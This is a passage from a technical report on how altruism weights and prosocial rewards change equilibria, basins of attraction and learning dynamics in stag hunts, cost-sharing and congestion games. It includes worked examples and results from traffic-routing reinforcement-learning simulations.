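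In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) use basins to define a measure of efficiency called the average price of anarchy. They weight the cost of each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it, then divide the total by the optimal cost. Their learners are selfish and follow replicator dynamics, in which actions that do better than average become more likely. In one family of coordination games, the ordinary price of anarchy grows without limit as a payoff parameter rises, but the average version stays between 1.15 and 1.21. A very bad equilibrium may therefore add little to the average if few starting points lead to it.

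### Both effects in one game

The next example, which was constructed for this report and not taken from any of the studies, combines the stag hunt and the cost-sharing game. Two agents play both games at once. Each agent chooses whether to hunt or forage and whether to use the cheap or the expensive resource, and its total cost is the sum of its costs in the two games. Stag hunt payoffs are converted to costs with the formula 9 − 3 × payoff, which leaves the thresholds unchanged.

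| Part | State | Cost to each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Both hunt | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Hunt | One hunts, one forages | 15 and 6 | 21 |
| Hunt | Both forage | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| Sharing | Both use the cheap resource | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Sharing | One uses each | 1 and 9 | 10 |
| Sharing | Both use the expensive resource | 4.5 and 4.5 | 9 |

The lowest possible total is 6 + 1 = 7. A choice in one part doesn't affect costs in the other, so the whole game is in equilibrium exactly when both parts are.

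When agents are selfish, the hunt is in equilibrium if both hunt or if both forage. In the sharing part, an agent on the higher-cost resource would cut its cost from 4.5 to 1 by switching alone, so in equilibrium both use the lower-cost one. The worst equilibrium has a total cost of 13 (12 from the hunt plus 1 from sharing), which is 1.86 times the optimum.

When α = 1, foraging together is still an equilibrium, because the total cost would rise from 12 to 21 if one agent hunted alone. Using the expensive resource together also becomes an equilibrium, because the total cost would rise from 9 to 10 if one agent switched. The worst equilibrium therefore costs 12 + 9 = 21, or 3 times the optimum.

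For the average, suppose both agents start with the same belief p about hunting and the same belief q about the cheap resource, where p and q are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Because the agents start with the same beliefs, they make the same choices, and seeing the other's choices strengthens each agent's belief.

Selfish agents hunt if p is above 0.75, which happens in 25% of cases, and always use the cheap resource. Their average total is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 12 + 1 = 11.5, or 1.64 times the optimum.

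When α = 1, the agents hunt in 62.5% of cases, so the hunt costs 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 12 = 8.25 on average. They use the cheap resource in 90% of cases, so the sharing part costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 on average. The average total is 10.05, or 1.44 times the optimum.

Altruism therefore makes the worst equilibrium 62% more expensive and lowers the average cost by 13%, in the same game with the same agents.

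| Final state | Total | Selfish | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt, cheap resource | 7 | 25% | 56.25% |
| Both forage, cheap resource | 13 | 75% | 33.75% |
| Both hunt, expensive resource | 15 | 0% | 6.25% |
| Both forage, expensive resource | 21 | 0% | 3.75% |

The altruistic agents reach the optimum more than twice as often as the selfish agents, but in 10% of cases they settle in a state worse than any equilibrium of the selfish agents. An experimenter who trained ten pairs of altruistic agents would have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing that state.

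The potential function shows the same contrast more sharply. For selfish agents, its minimiser is foraging with the cheap resource, with a total of 13. At α = 1, its minimiser is the optimum, with a total of 7. With little noise and enough time, moving from selfish agents to α = 1 would therefore take logit learners from 1.86 times the optimum to the optimum, while the worst equilibrium rises from 1.86 to 3 times the optimum.

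These figures leave out equilibria in which agents randomise. Including them would make the worst case for altruistic agents even worse, at about 24.5, but leave the selfish worst case at 13. These equilibria don't affect the average, because agents reach them only if they start exactly at a threshold.

The gap between the two measures can be arbitrarily large. If the expensive resource costs D instead of 9, the altruistic agents end up on it when q is below 1/(D + 1), and their cost is then D − 1 higher than on the cheap one. The average loss is (D − 1)/(D + 1), which is always below 1. With D at one million, the worst equilibrium costs about 143,000 times the optimum, but the average total is only about 10.25, still lower than the 11.5 for selfish agents.

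### What depends on the starting points

The optimum and the two worst equilibria follow from the costs alone. The averages also depend on the assumed starting beliefs, and Panageas and Piliouras likewise treat the distribution of starting points as something the analyst has to choose. With D back at 9, altruism changes the result only for some of these beliefs. It saves 6 when p is between 0.375 and 0.75, because the agents now hunt instead of foraging. It costs 8 when q is below 0.1. The average total therefore changes by

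8 × (chance that q is below 0.1) − 6 × (chance that p is between 0.375 and 0.75)

With uniform beliefs this is 0.8 − 2.25 = −1.45, since altruistic agents average 10.05 and selfish ones 11.5. Other beliefs can reverse the sign. If p remains uniform, altruism raises the average once q is below 0.1 in more than about 28% of cases. Agents might always start with the expensive resource if they take over a system in which everyone already uses it. Altruistic agents would then average 17.25, while selfish ones would switch to the cheap resource and still average 11.5. Altruism also brings no benefit if agents are confident from the start that their partners will hunt, since selfish agents with p above 0.75 hunt anyway.

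Giving both agents the same starting belief is also a simplification. If each agent draws its own beliefs, some pairs start on opposite sides of a threshold, and their outcome depends on the learning rule. If all these pairs end in the worse equilibrium, the overall average is about 12.6 for selfish agents and 12.2 for altruistic ones. If they all end in the better equilibrium, the averages are about 10.4 and 7.9. Altruism lowers the average in both cases, but the ranges overlap, so the result could reverse under a learning rule that tended to lead these pairs to the better equilibrium when the agents are selfish and to the worse one when they are altruistic.

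Finally, the calculation assumes agents never experiment once they have settled. Under the logit rule with T = 1, a fully altruistic agent that reconsiders while both use the expensive resource switches to the cheap one about 27% of the time, because switching raises the total by only 1. When both forage, such an agent tries hunting only about once in 8,100 times, because hunting alone raises the total by 9. Learners with this much noise would soon leave the expensive-resource equilibrium, which altruism created, but could stay for a long time in the foraging equilibrium, which existed before.

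## Do learning agents stay away from the worst equilibria?

Smoothness, the method behind most of the bounds on the worst equilibrium, also limits how much worse off learning agents can leave the group. Roughgarden developed it partly because a bound on equilibria is of little use if the agents never reach one. The limit holds even for agents that keep changing their actions, if their learning leaves them with no regret.

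### What the bound guarantees

Suppose agents play the same game in many rounds, and let s_t be the joint state in round t. For each agent, take its perceived cost in that round and subtract what the cost would have been if that agent alone had played its part of the optimum s*. Let R_t be the sum of these differences over all agents. Chen and colleagues show that the smoothness inequality then gives

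C(s_t) ≤ [λC(s*) + R_t] / (1 − μ)

At an equilibrium, no agent's difference is positive, so R_t is at most zero and the usual bound of λ/(1 − μ) holds. No-regret learners may never reach an equilibrium, but each learner's average cost ends up no higher than it would have been under any fixed action, including its part of the optimum. The average of R_t therefore also ends up at or below zero, and the same bound applies to the average social cost.

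The formula also covers learners that have some regret. For fully altruistic agents in a linear congestion game, λ = 3 and μ = 0, so their average social cost is at most 3 times the optimum plus their average total regret. In cost-sharing games, the bound of n/(1 − α) is not finite at α = 1, so the method gives no guarantee for fully altruistic learners in those games.

When the bound is finite, it limits how bad the outcome can be but doesn't predict which outcome the agents will reach. If all three agents in the six-resource game take their long options in every round, they always get the worst-case outcome, yet they meet the no-regret condition because none of them would have done better by switching alone.

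Piliouras and colleagues prove that no-regret agents in some linear congestion games can also play strictly dominated actions in every round, meaning actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. This is possible because an agent's regret depends only on how its results compare with always playing the same action. An agent that switches among several dominated actions, in coordination with the others, can still do as well as it would have with any fixed action. The proof uses learning rules chosen to produce this result, so it does not show that ordinary learners behave this way.

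Unless P = NP, no efficient learning rule can guarantee higher welfare than the worst equilibrium in every game. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) studies coarse correlated equilibria, the patterns of joint play that no-regret learning approaches. It shows that in many-player games with a compact description, finding such an equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one is NP-hard. A more optimistic claim therefore has to rely on the particular game, the learning rule or the starting point.

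### Why learners may do better

The average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin of attraction, can be far below the worst case. Panageas and Piliouras calculated it for selfish agents that follow replicator dynamics from uniformly random starting policies. When n agents each choose one of n identical machines, and the outcome is measured by the load on the busiest machine, the ordinary price of anarchy grows without limit as n rises, but the average version is exactly 1. When many agents must each coordinate with one central agent, the average version is at most 1.42 for any number of agents, while the worst case again has no limit.

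They also calculated the exact basins in a stag hunt where joint hunting pays each agent 5 and joint foraging pays each 2. An agent that hunts alone gets 0 and its partner gets 4. A selfish agent should hunt if it expects its partner to hunt with probability above 2/3. Under replicator dynamics, 26% of starting points lead to joint hunting and 74% to joint foraging.

With full altruism (α = 1), an agent loses nothing by hunting alone, because the pair's total payoff is 4 whether both forage or only one hunts. It strictly prefers to hunt if there is any chance that its partner will. Joint foraging is still an equilibrium, so the optimal total payoff remains 2.5 times that of the worst equilibrium. But replicator learners that start with any positive probability of hunting always end up hunting together, so the average price of anarchy falls from 1.79 to 1.

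The foraging equilibrium loses its basin of attraction because it depends on a tie in payoffs. Piliouras and colleagues found the same weakness in the standard examples showing that the selfish bound of 2.5 for linear congestion games is exact. To reach the bound, an example must leave no slack in the smoothness argument, so each agent must be exactly indifferent between its action in the bad equilibrium and its action in the optimum.

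In the selfish six-resource game, where each delay equals the number of users, let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the other two agents take their short options. For the remaining agent, the long option costs

2q₁ + 2q₂

more than the short one. The difference is zero only if both of the others are certain to take their long options. If each of them takes the short option just 1% of the time, the long option already costs 0.04 more. The agent then shifts towards the short option, which makes the long option even less attractive to the others.

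Piliouras and colleagues prove that bad equilibria of this type are strict saddles of the potential function. A saddle is a point from which a surface falls in some directions and rises in others, like a mountain pass. For learning rules that still respond fully to cost differences when an agent has almost abandoned an action, the starting points that lead to the bad equilibrium have measure zero, so a randomly chosen one has no chance of leading there. Replicator learners respond very slowly near such points, and the general theorem shows only that the equilibrium is unstable for them. A stronger result holds in the six-resource game, where no replicator path approaches the bad state if every agent starts with some chance of taking its short option.

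A related argument covers equilibria in which agents randomise. When one agent changes its own probabilities, the expected potential changes linearly, so its surface has no curvature in that direction. The curvatures in all directions therefore add up to zero. Unless the surface is completely flat, it curves downwards in some direction, and learners can leave the equilibrium. This argument requires only a potential function, so it also applies to altruistic agents with equal weights. It includes the equilibrium in which agents choose at random among identical machines, which remained inefficient at every altruism weight.

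The α = 1 version of the altruistic six-resource game has the same kind of tie. The calculation is similar, although Piliouras and colleagues did not study altruistic agents and their theorem does not cover this game. If a fully altruistic agent takes its long option instead of its short one, the total delay is higher by 6q₁ + 6q₂. Replicator learners with α = 1 would therefore leave the state where total delay is 3 times the optimum, just as selfish learners leave the one where it is 2.5 times the optimum.

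The average price of anarchy across basins is still a ratio, and Piliouras and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every cost changes the ratio between outcomes without changing any agent's behaviour. If ten agents can settle on a total cost of 1 or 10, the ratio is 10. If each agent also incurs an unavoidable cost of 1, the totals become 11 and 20, and the ratio falls to 1.8. They also construct congestion games in which even the average price of anarchy is arbitrarily high. The delays in these games are positive at every possible load but follow a formula with a negative constant. A basin calculation is therefore easier to interpret as a set of outcomes with their probabilities than as a single ratio.

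### When altruism replaces the tie with a preference

A tie in a worst-case example comes from its design, and real costs rarely match so exactly. Piliouras and colleagues reply that a small change to the costs gives the bad equilibrium only a negligible basin of attraction. This fits the version of the altruistic six-resource game with slightly lower delays on the H resources, where agents strictly prefer to stay in the bad state. If all agents start with the same estimate of the probability that each other agent takes its short option, they stay in the bad state only when that estimate is below 0.9%.

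However, altruism is often not a small change. In the bad state of the earlier game, where each delay equals the number of users, an agent that leaves by itself keeps the same delay but raises the group's total from 15 to 16. A selfish agent is indifferent between leaving and staying, but an agent with any positive α strictly prefers to stay.

Suppose each agent believes that each of the others will take the short option with probability q. The long option costs the agent itself 4q more than the short one, and it changes the group's total by 8q − 1. Weighting these by 1 − α and α gives

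4(1 + α)q − α

so the agent takes the long option when q is below α/[4(1 + α)]. The threshold is zero for selfish agents, 8.3% at α = 0.5 and 12.5% at α = 1. The worst equilibrium costs 2.5 times the optimum at all three weights, but only altruistic agents have a range of starting beliefs that leads to it.

The effect can be much larger in cost-sharing games. Suppose n fully altruistic agents choose between a cheap resource that costs 1 and an expensive one that costs c. If the other n − 1 agents use both resources, the group pays for both whatever the last agent does. Its choice matters in only two cases:

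- If all the others are on the cheap resource, joining them saves the group c.
- If all the others are on the expensive resource, joining them saves the group 1.

When each of the others takes the cheap resource independently with probability q, these cases have probabilities q^(n−1) and (1 − q)^(n−1). The agent therefore prefers the cheap resource if

c × q^(n−1) > (1 − q)^(n−1)

which is the same as

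q > 1 / (1 + c^(1/(n−1)))

With two agents and c = 9, this gives the threshold of 0.1 from the earlier two-agent example. With ten agents and c = 10, the threshold is 0.44.

Now suppose that all ten agents start with the same q, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that seeing the others' choices strengthens their beliefs. In 44% of cases, the fully altruistic agents settle on the expensive resource, and the group's cost is 10 instead of 1. Their average cost is about 4.9 times the optimum. Selfish agents have the same worst equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium only because of a tie, so they choose the cheap resource from any q above zero, and their average cost equals the optimum.

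The next table compares the two games under the same assumption about starting beliefs. The worst equilibria are those in which agents don't randomise.

| Cost relative to the optimum | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six resources, worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Six resources, average | 1 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| Cost sharing with n = c = 10, worst equilibrium | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost sharing with n = c = 10, average | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

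In both games, the harm appears in the average outcome but not in the worst case, the reverse of the stag hunt. A moderate altruism weight avoids most of this harm in the cost-sharing game. At α = 0.5, the threshold is only about 0.09, because an agent still gives its own share enough weight to move first.

In the two-agent example, a higher c shrank the bad equilibrium's basin enough to limit the average loss. This effect is much weaker with ten agents. Even when c is a million, the threshold is still about 0.18, and the average cost is roughly 177,000 times the optimum.

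These averages assume uniformly distributed beliefs, but many reinforcement learners start differently. If their first policies are close to random, q starts near 0.5, just above the threshold of 0.44, and in principle ten such agents would learn to use the cheap resource. But when the other nine choose at random, a fully altruistic agent's choice affects the group's cost in only 2 rounds out of 512. On average, choosing the cheap resource saves the group less than 0.02 per round, out of a total of about 11. A selfish agent in the same position expects a cost of 0.2 on the cheap resource and 2 on the expensive one, so its reward signal is about 100 times as strong. Sampling noise could easily push the altruistic agents below the threshold before they learn anything useful.

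### Shared rewards and risky coordination

Even with a fully shared reward, agents can fail to coordinate if a good action looks bad while their partners are experimenting. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied this problem with Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards it receives. The paper compared agents that ignore their partners with agents that learn the values of joint actions. Whether the agents reached the best equilibrium or a worse one depended on the game and on how they explored.

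Their climbing game shows the difficulty. Both agents receive the reward in the cell that their two choices select.

| First agent's choice | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B | Second agent chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents earn the most when both choose A. Against a partner that chooses at random, however, the first agent averages −6.3 with A, −5.7 with B and 1.7 with C. The second agent's average is also highest with C. Once both favour C, the first agent can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by moving to B, and the second can then raise it to 7 by following. They stop there because an agent that switched to A alone would lose 30 instead of earning 7.

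The penalty game adds the problem of choosing between two equally good outcomes. The agents each get 10 if both choose A or both choose C, and 2 if both choose B. They are penalized if one chooses A and the other C, and get nothing otherwise. If the penalty is greater than 8, B looks best to an agent whose partner chooses at random, although both choosing B is the worst of the three equilibria.

A larger altruism weight can't help in either game because the agents already share all rewards, but changing the learning rule can. An agent might ignore most low rewards early in training, when its partner's experiments cause many of them. If it judged each action in the climbing game by the highest reward it had produced so far, it would rate A at 11 and choose it. This optimism is a disadvantage when rewards are noisy, because a lucky result makes a poor action look good.

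Starting policies matter here too. Random early play makes the best action in the climbing game look dangerous, but the language-model team that Zarov and colleagues trained on a shared reward didn't have to start with random play.

### Learning steps that are too large

Learners can also do worse than every equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove this for a large population of selfish drivers who choose between two identical roads. Each road's delay is proportional to x^p, where x is the share of traffic using it. The only equilibrium that uses both roads is an even split, which is also optimal.

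The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule that moves traffic away from a road in proportion to its delay. If x is the share on the first road today, tomorrow's share is

x / [x + (1 − x) × e^(a(x^p − (1 − x)^p))]

Here a is the size of the learning step multiplied by the delay on a road that carries all the traffic. When a is small, the traffic settles at an even split. When a is above 2^(p+1)/p, drivers overreact to the previous day's delays. Most of them move to the road that was emptier, find it crowded, and move back the next day. From almost every starting point, the traffic ends up alternating between the same two uneven splits.

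With linear delays and a = 5.5, for example, one road carries about 10% of the traffic one day and 90% the next. Total delay is then 64% above the optimum, although with selfish drivers at equilibrium it is never more than 33% above the optimum on any network with linear delays. As a grows, nearly everyone uses the same road each day, and total delay approaches 2^p times the optimum. With p = 4, the change is abrupt. Once a passes 8, each road's share of the traffic swings between roughly 3% and 97%, and total delay is about 14 times the optimum.

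The no-regret guarantee doesn't apply to these drivers because their regret never shrinks. In the extreme case, each driver is on the full road every day. A driver who always took the same road would find it full on half of the days and empty on the rest, which would halve the driver's average delay. The drivers lose this difference every day, so their total regret grows in proportion to time, and the R_t term in the formula for learners with regret never disappears.

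Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule only if its steps are small enough for the range of costs and the number of rounds. Piliouras and colleagues argue that drivers can't easily meet this condition, because they would need to know the total traffic and how steeply delays rise. Small steps also slow learning. With m routes and steps that shrink at a standard rate, the time needed to approach the equilibrium can grow as m^(2p), which is on the order of 100 million rounds for ten routes and p = 4.

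A prosocial reward can make this problem worse. On these roads, counting the delay to others multiplies a driver's perceived delay by 1 + αp without moving the equilibrium, which has the same effect as making the learning step 1 + αp times as large. With linear delays and a = 3, selfish drivers settle at the optimum, but with the same step, the share of fully altruistic drivers on one road alternates between about 7% and 93%, and total delay is 74% above the optimum.

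| Power p | Largest stable a, selfish | Largest stable a, α = 1 | Limit of the cost ratio when unstable | Bound for selfish equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 16 | 2.15 |

A developer can prevent this effect by dividing the combined reward by 1 + αp, or by reducing the learning step to match. But someone who adds a prosocial term without changing the other training settings could mistake the resulting oscillation for a consequence of altruism itself.

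Like multiplicative weights, projected gradient descent, another standard method, can be unstable. Piliouras and colleagues give a two-road example in which the share of drivers on one road goes from 10% to 70%, then to 90%, and then back to 10%. In such a system, a cycle of three values implies that other starting points produce chaotic paths, which never settle into any cycle. Differences between drivers may not prevent this, since earlier work that Piliouras and colleagues cite found chaos in populations with varied learning rates.

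### What decides the outcome

Whether learners avoid a bad equilibrium depends first on what happens to an agent if it is the only one to leave. If it does just as well after leaving, as in the examples showing that the worst-case bound for selfish congestion games is tight, small changes in the other agents' strategies can be enough to draw everyone away. If it does worse, learners that start close enough to the equilibrium and take small steps will stay near it.

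How close they have to start depends largely on how many agents must move before leaving becomes worthwhile. In the altruistic six-resource game, only one other agent has to take its short option. In the cost-sharing game with ten fully altruistic agents, the first agent to leave the expensive resource raises the total cost by 1, the next eight don't change it, and only the tenth lowers it, by 10. Altruism increases the penalty for moving first in this game but reduces it in the stag hunt.

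The learning rule can affect the outcome even when the game and the starting points stay the same. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that update their estimates gradually and don't always change their behaviour at once. It proves that one equilibrium attracts between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points. If the agents value the future highly and rarely explore, this equilibrium can attract more starting points under gradual updates than under updates that replace the old estimate completely.

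For most games, nobody has an exact formula for the basins. *Agentic Markets* (2025) describes a way to estimate part of a basin for gradient-based learners and applies it with a fixed learning rate of 0.05. The method also works in games with too many dimensions to plot. Each estimate holds for one game and one learning rate. Changing the altruism weight changes the reward, and therefore the game, so a developer who does this has to repeat the estimate.

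## What happens when prosocial learners are tested in congestion games?

Most of the training studies so far used stag hunts and social dilemmas, while the bounds that rise with altruism come from congestion games. A few groups have also trained prosocial agents in congestion games, mostly by letting simulated cars learn which route to take.

### Automated cars in two towns

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic on the road networks of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 cars, and Provins, with 523. Every car makes the same trip each day and has four routes to choose from. For the first 300 days, all the drivers are human, simulated with a standard model of route choice. Some of the cars then become automated and learn by policy gradient for 10,000 simulated days, each treating the others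 as part of its environment. The researchers then measured travel times over 100 more days without learning and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds.

Each automated car's reward is

−(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to others)

A car's marginal cost is the delay it causes other cars. The researchers measured it by simulating the same day again without that car, keeping every other car on its route, and comparing the others' travel times.

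If the other cars keep to their routes, β gives a car the same incentives as an altruism weight of α = β. Suppose the others' trips take 485 minutes in total without the car, 500 if it takes route A and 490 if it takes route B. Its own trip takes 10 minutes on A and 12 on B. With β = 0.1, its reward is −10 − 1.5 = −11.5 on A and −12 − 0.5 = −12.5 on B. An agent with α = 0.1 has a perceived cost of 10 + 50 = 60 on A and 12 + 49 = 61 on B. The car and the agent both prefer A by 1, because the 485 minutes are the same on either route. The match is less exact in the simulator, because cars leave one after another and automated cars can see how long earlier trips took. A later car may therefore react to an earlier one's choice, and the second simulation leaves that reaction out.

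The table gives the change in average travel time in Ingolstadt after 40% of the cars became automated. A plus sign means longer trips.

| Reward | Human drivers | Automated cars | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| β = 0.1 | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |
| β = 0.2 | about +1.0% | about −2.5% | about −0.4% |

Selfish automated cars saved time partly at the human drivers' expense in both towns and at every share of automated cars the researchers tested. A small prosocial term removed about a third of that harm. Human drivers gained 0.6 percentage points, about three times the standard deviation between runs. The automated cars gained only 0.05 points, and their results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. Psarou and colleagues report that the direction was the same in every run, so this tiny gain may be real.

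Raising β further helped human drivers slightly but hurt the automated cars much more. Overall travel times increased at β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at β = 1 in Provins.

The human drivers in these simulations stopped learning on day 300 and kept choosing routes at their old frequencies, so Brown's explanation for harm from partial altruism, that selfish drivers fill the space altruists leave, can't apply here. In a congestion game where the human drivers' routes are fixed, total travel time in the state with the lowest potential never increases as α rises towards 1. If total travel time rose anyway, either the cars settled in some other equilibrium, or they hadn't learned their new task well, or the simulated junctions don't behave like a congestion game. We can't determine which from the travel times alone.

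Running a second simulation for every automated car takes a lot of computation, since about 414 cars over 10,000 days need 4.14 million extra runs. Psarou and colleagues therefore also tried giving the prosocial reward only to the cars whose route choices had the largest effect on total travel time. With the top 40%, the overall saving was 0.76%, close to the 0.88% with all of them. When only the top 10% had the reward, their own trips became 0.18% longer, while the remaining automated cars saved 4.21%. Some of that difference may not be due to the reward, since influential cars might gain less from automation even when they are selfish.

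### When the equilibrium was already good

A year earlier, much of the same team had reported larger gains in a much smaller network. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), 22 drivers chose between two routes. Drivers on the shorter route had to give way at a junction to those on the slightly longer one. Each driver, and the group as a whole, does best if all of them take the shorter route. The human drivers had settled on it after 200 days, and ten of them then switched to automated cars that had to learn from scratch.

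One car on the longer route can delay several on the shorter one, including cars that left before it. In one sampled state, removing one priority car would have saved another car 21 seconds. A selfish learner on the shorter route therefore has slower trips on days when other learners experiment with the longer one.

The researchers trained the cars with three common methods. UCB keeps a running estimate for each route and favours routes it has tried less. MAPPO is an actor-critic method in which agents train together and act separately, and IDQN is a form of Q-learning in which each car has its own neural network. The table shows average travel times in seconds at the end of training, in the version without random traffic.

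| Method | Selfish: automated | Selfish: human | Prosocial: automated | Prosocial: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

Averaged over all 22 drivers, trips took 17% to 22% longer with selfish cars. Adding random variation to the traffic hardly changed this result. Whether a car counted the delay it caused everyone or only the other automated cars also made little difference.

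None of this gain came from a better equilibrium. Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of routes for the ten automated cars and found a single equilibrium, with every car on the shorter route. It remained the only equilibrium for the positive values of β they checked, up to 100. That equilibrium is also the optimum, so this small game has a price of anarchy of 1. The selfish learners still ended up well above the optimum because they had not reached equilibrium by the end of training. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites other studies in which learners in congestion games settle away from equilibrium or become chaotic.

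*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a two-road example of the opposite situation. One road always takes 1 unit of time, and the other takes x units when a share x of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers all take the second road and spend 1 unit each, while an even split would average 0.75. Better learning can't close this gap, because the selfish learners are already at equilibrium. Charging each driver for the delay they cause does close it. In the two-route network, by contrast, the prosocial reward only helped learners reach the equilibrium their incentives already led to.

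The reward in that experiment was also far from a moderate altruism weight. The researchers passed each other car's delay through the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1, so a 3-second delay and a 21-second delay count almost the same. They then multiplied the sum by β = 200. Delaying one other car by a few seconds therefore reduced a car's reward by nearly 200 points, while its own trip reduced it by about 60. No α reproduces this reward, because the levelling-off also stops the counterfactual term from cancelling between routes.

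Psarou and colleagues argue more generally that the prosocial term leaves equilibria unchanged, assuming that a move that saves the mover time doesn't increase the others' total time. This assumption holds in their network but fails in the six-resource game, where an agent that leaves the bad state saves time and delays the rest.

They also ran a short test on the real network of Saint-Arnoult, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ. Ten of 111 cars were automated and trained for 300 days with β = 0.3. Total travel time was about 5 seconds lower than with selfish cars, out of 27,494, but the selfish result varied by more than 15 seconds between runs. The ten automated cars together saved about 7 seconds, roughly what one of them saved by itself. These differences are too small to show an effect in either direction.

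### Six rewards in one small town

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of reward and let the human drivers respond. It simulated 1,200 cars in the Hungarian town of Csömör, each with three possible routes. After 1,000 days, 377 of the cars became automated and learned by deep Q-learning. The human drivers kept their habits for the next 3,000 days, then resumed learning for the last 2,000. The results below are averages of three runs, and a plus sign again means longer trips.

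| Reward | What it counts | Automated cars | Human drivers | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own time | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Social | Half own time, half everyone's average | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Collaborative | Half own time, half the automated cars' average | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Competitive | Own time doubled, minus the human drivers' average | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
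| Altruistic | Everyone's average | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Malicious | Minus the human drivers' average | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

The social reward is close to selfish on the common scale, although it looks strongly prosocial. If the average covers N cars, the car's own time has a weight of ½ + 1/(2N) and each other car's has 1/(2N), which gives α = 1/(N + 1). Akman and colleagues averaged over cars that started within five minutes of each other. That would be about 200 cars if the starts were spread evenly over the hour, but most cars left in the busy middle, so α was about 0.005 or less for a typical car. This is a twentieth of the weight that helped in Ingolstadt, so it isn't surprising that the social and selfish cars behaved almost identically.

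The altruistic reward, which corresponds to α = 1, was meant to make the cars minimise everyone's average travel time, but that average ended up 8% higher than with selfish cars. The automated cars spread over slower routes, and human drivers moved into some of the space they left. This resembles Brown's worst case, in which the altruists' longer trips do almost nothing for anyone else.

Akman and colleagues suggest that the altruistic behaviour was hard to learn. Their data support this, because the networks' error in predicting their reward fell steadily while the reward itself barely improved. If one car's choice adds a minute to the others' total delay, the average over 200 cars changes by only 0.3 seconds. A network can therefore predict the average well and still barely distinguish the better route from the worse one. The cars would then choose routes more or less arbitrarily, which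 fits the spread over slower roads, but a bad equilibrium would fit too. Checking whether any single car could have lowered the average by switching routes would separate the two explanations.

### The same incentive with less noise

Two rewards can rank every choice in the same order and still be very different to learn from. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked on this problem for computer networks, where each router has to decide where to send its traffic. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, define a reward that they call the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. Later authors call it a difference reward:

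(the group's result) − (the group's result without this agent's effects)

Their proof that it gives the right incentives takes a few lines. The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so any change in its behaviour changes the difference reward by exactly as much as it changes the group's result. If the group's result is minus the total travel time, removing a car takes away its own trip and the delay it causes. The difference reward is then

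−(own travel time) − (delay caused to others)

which is the Ingolstadt reward with β = 1. A car that receives the full total, a car that receives the difference reward and an agent with α = 1 all have the same best choice in any given situation, and therefore the same equilibria.

A learner may gain a lot from a reward that leaves out what it can't influence. In an invented example, 1,000 cars have trip times that vary independently from day to day, each with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and one car can lower the total by 1 minute by taking the better of two routes. The total has a standard deviation of about 32 minutes, so the car would have to try each route about 8,000 times for the average difference between them to reach twice its standard error. If the car affects only ten trips, and subtracting the second simulation removes the variation in all the others, about 80 tries of each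 route are enough, a hundredth as many.

When the delay on each road follows a known formula, a designer can calculate the delay caused by one more car without running a second simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) trains a routing agent with a reward equal to the negative of c(v) + v × c′(v), summed over the roads in the route. Here v is the number of cars on the road, c(v) is its travel time and c′(v) is the rate at which that time rises with traffic. The second term, v × c′(v), is the delay one more car causes other drivers, which is the amount Pigou's toll would charge.

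In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, routers that learned from an approximate difference reward did better than routers that always sent their traffic along its fastest path. Costs were up to 32% higher with the selfish rule, even though it used accurate load information and the learners had only rough estimates. Psarou and colleagues describe a similar 2014 result for road traffic, in which Rafael Grunitzki and colleagues achieved lower average travel times with difference rewards than with selfish ones.

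These comparisons are between a difference reward and a selfish one, so they don't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the cleaner signal. The reward used a shared average in Csömör and marginal costs in Ingolstadt, but the towns, learning methods and altruism weights also differed, so the evidence for the cleaner signal comes more from the calculation than from a direct test. A difference reward also doesn't protect against a bad equilibrium. In the six-resource game, it gives fully altruistic agents the same reason not to switch resources as the shared total does.

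### Braess's paradox and a weight of 0.1

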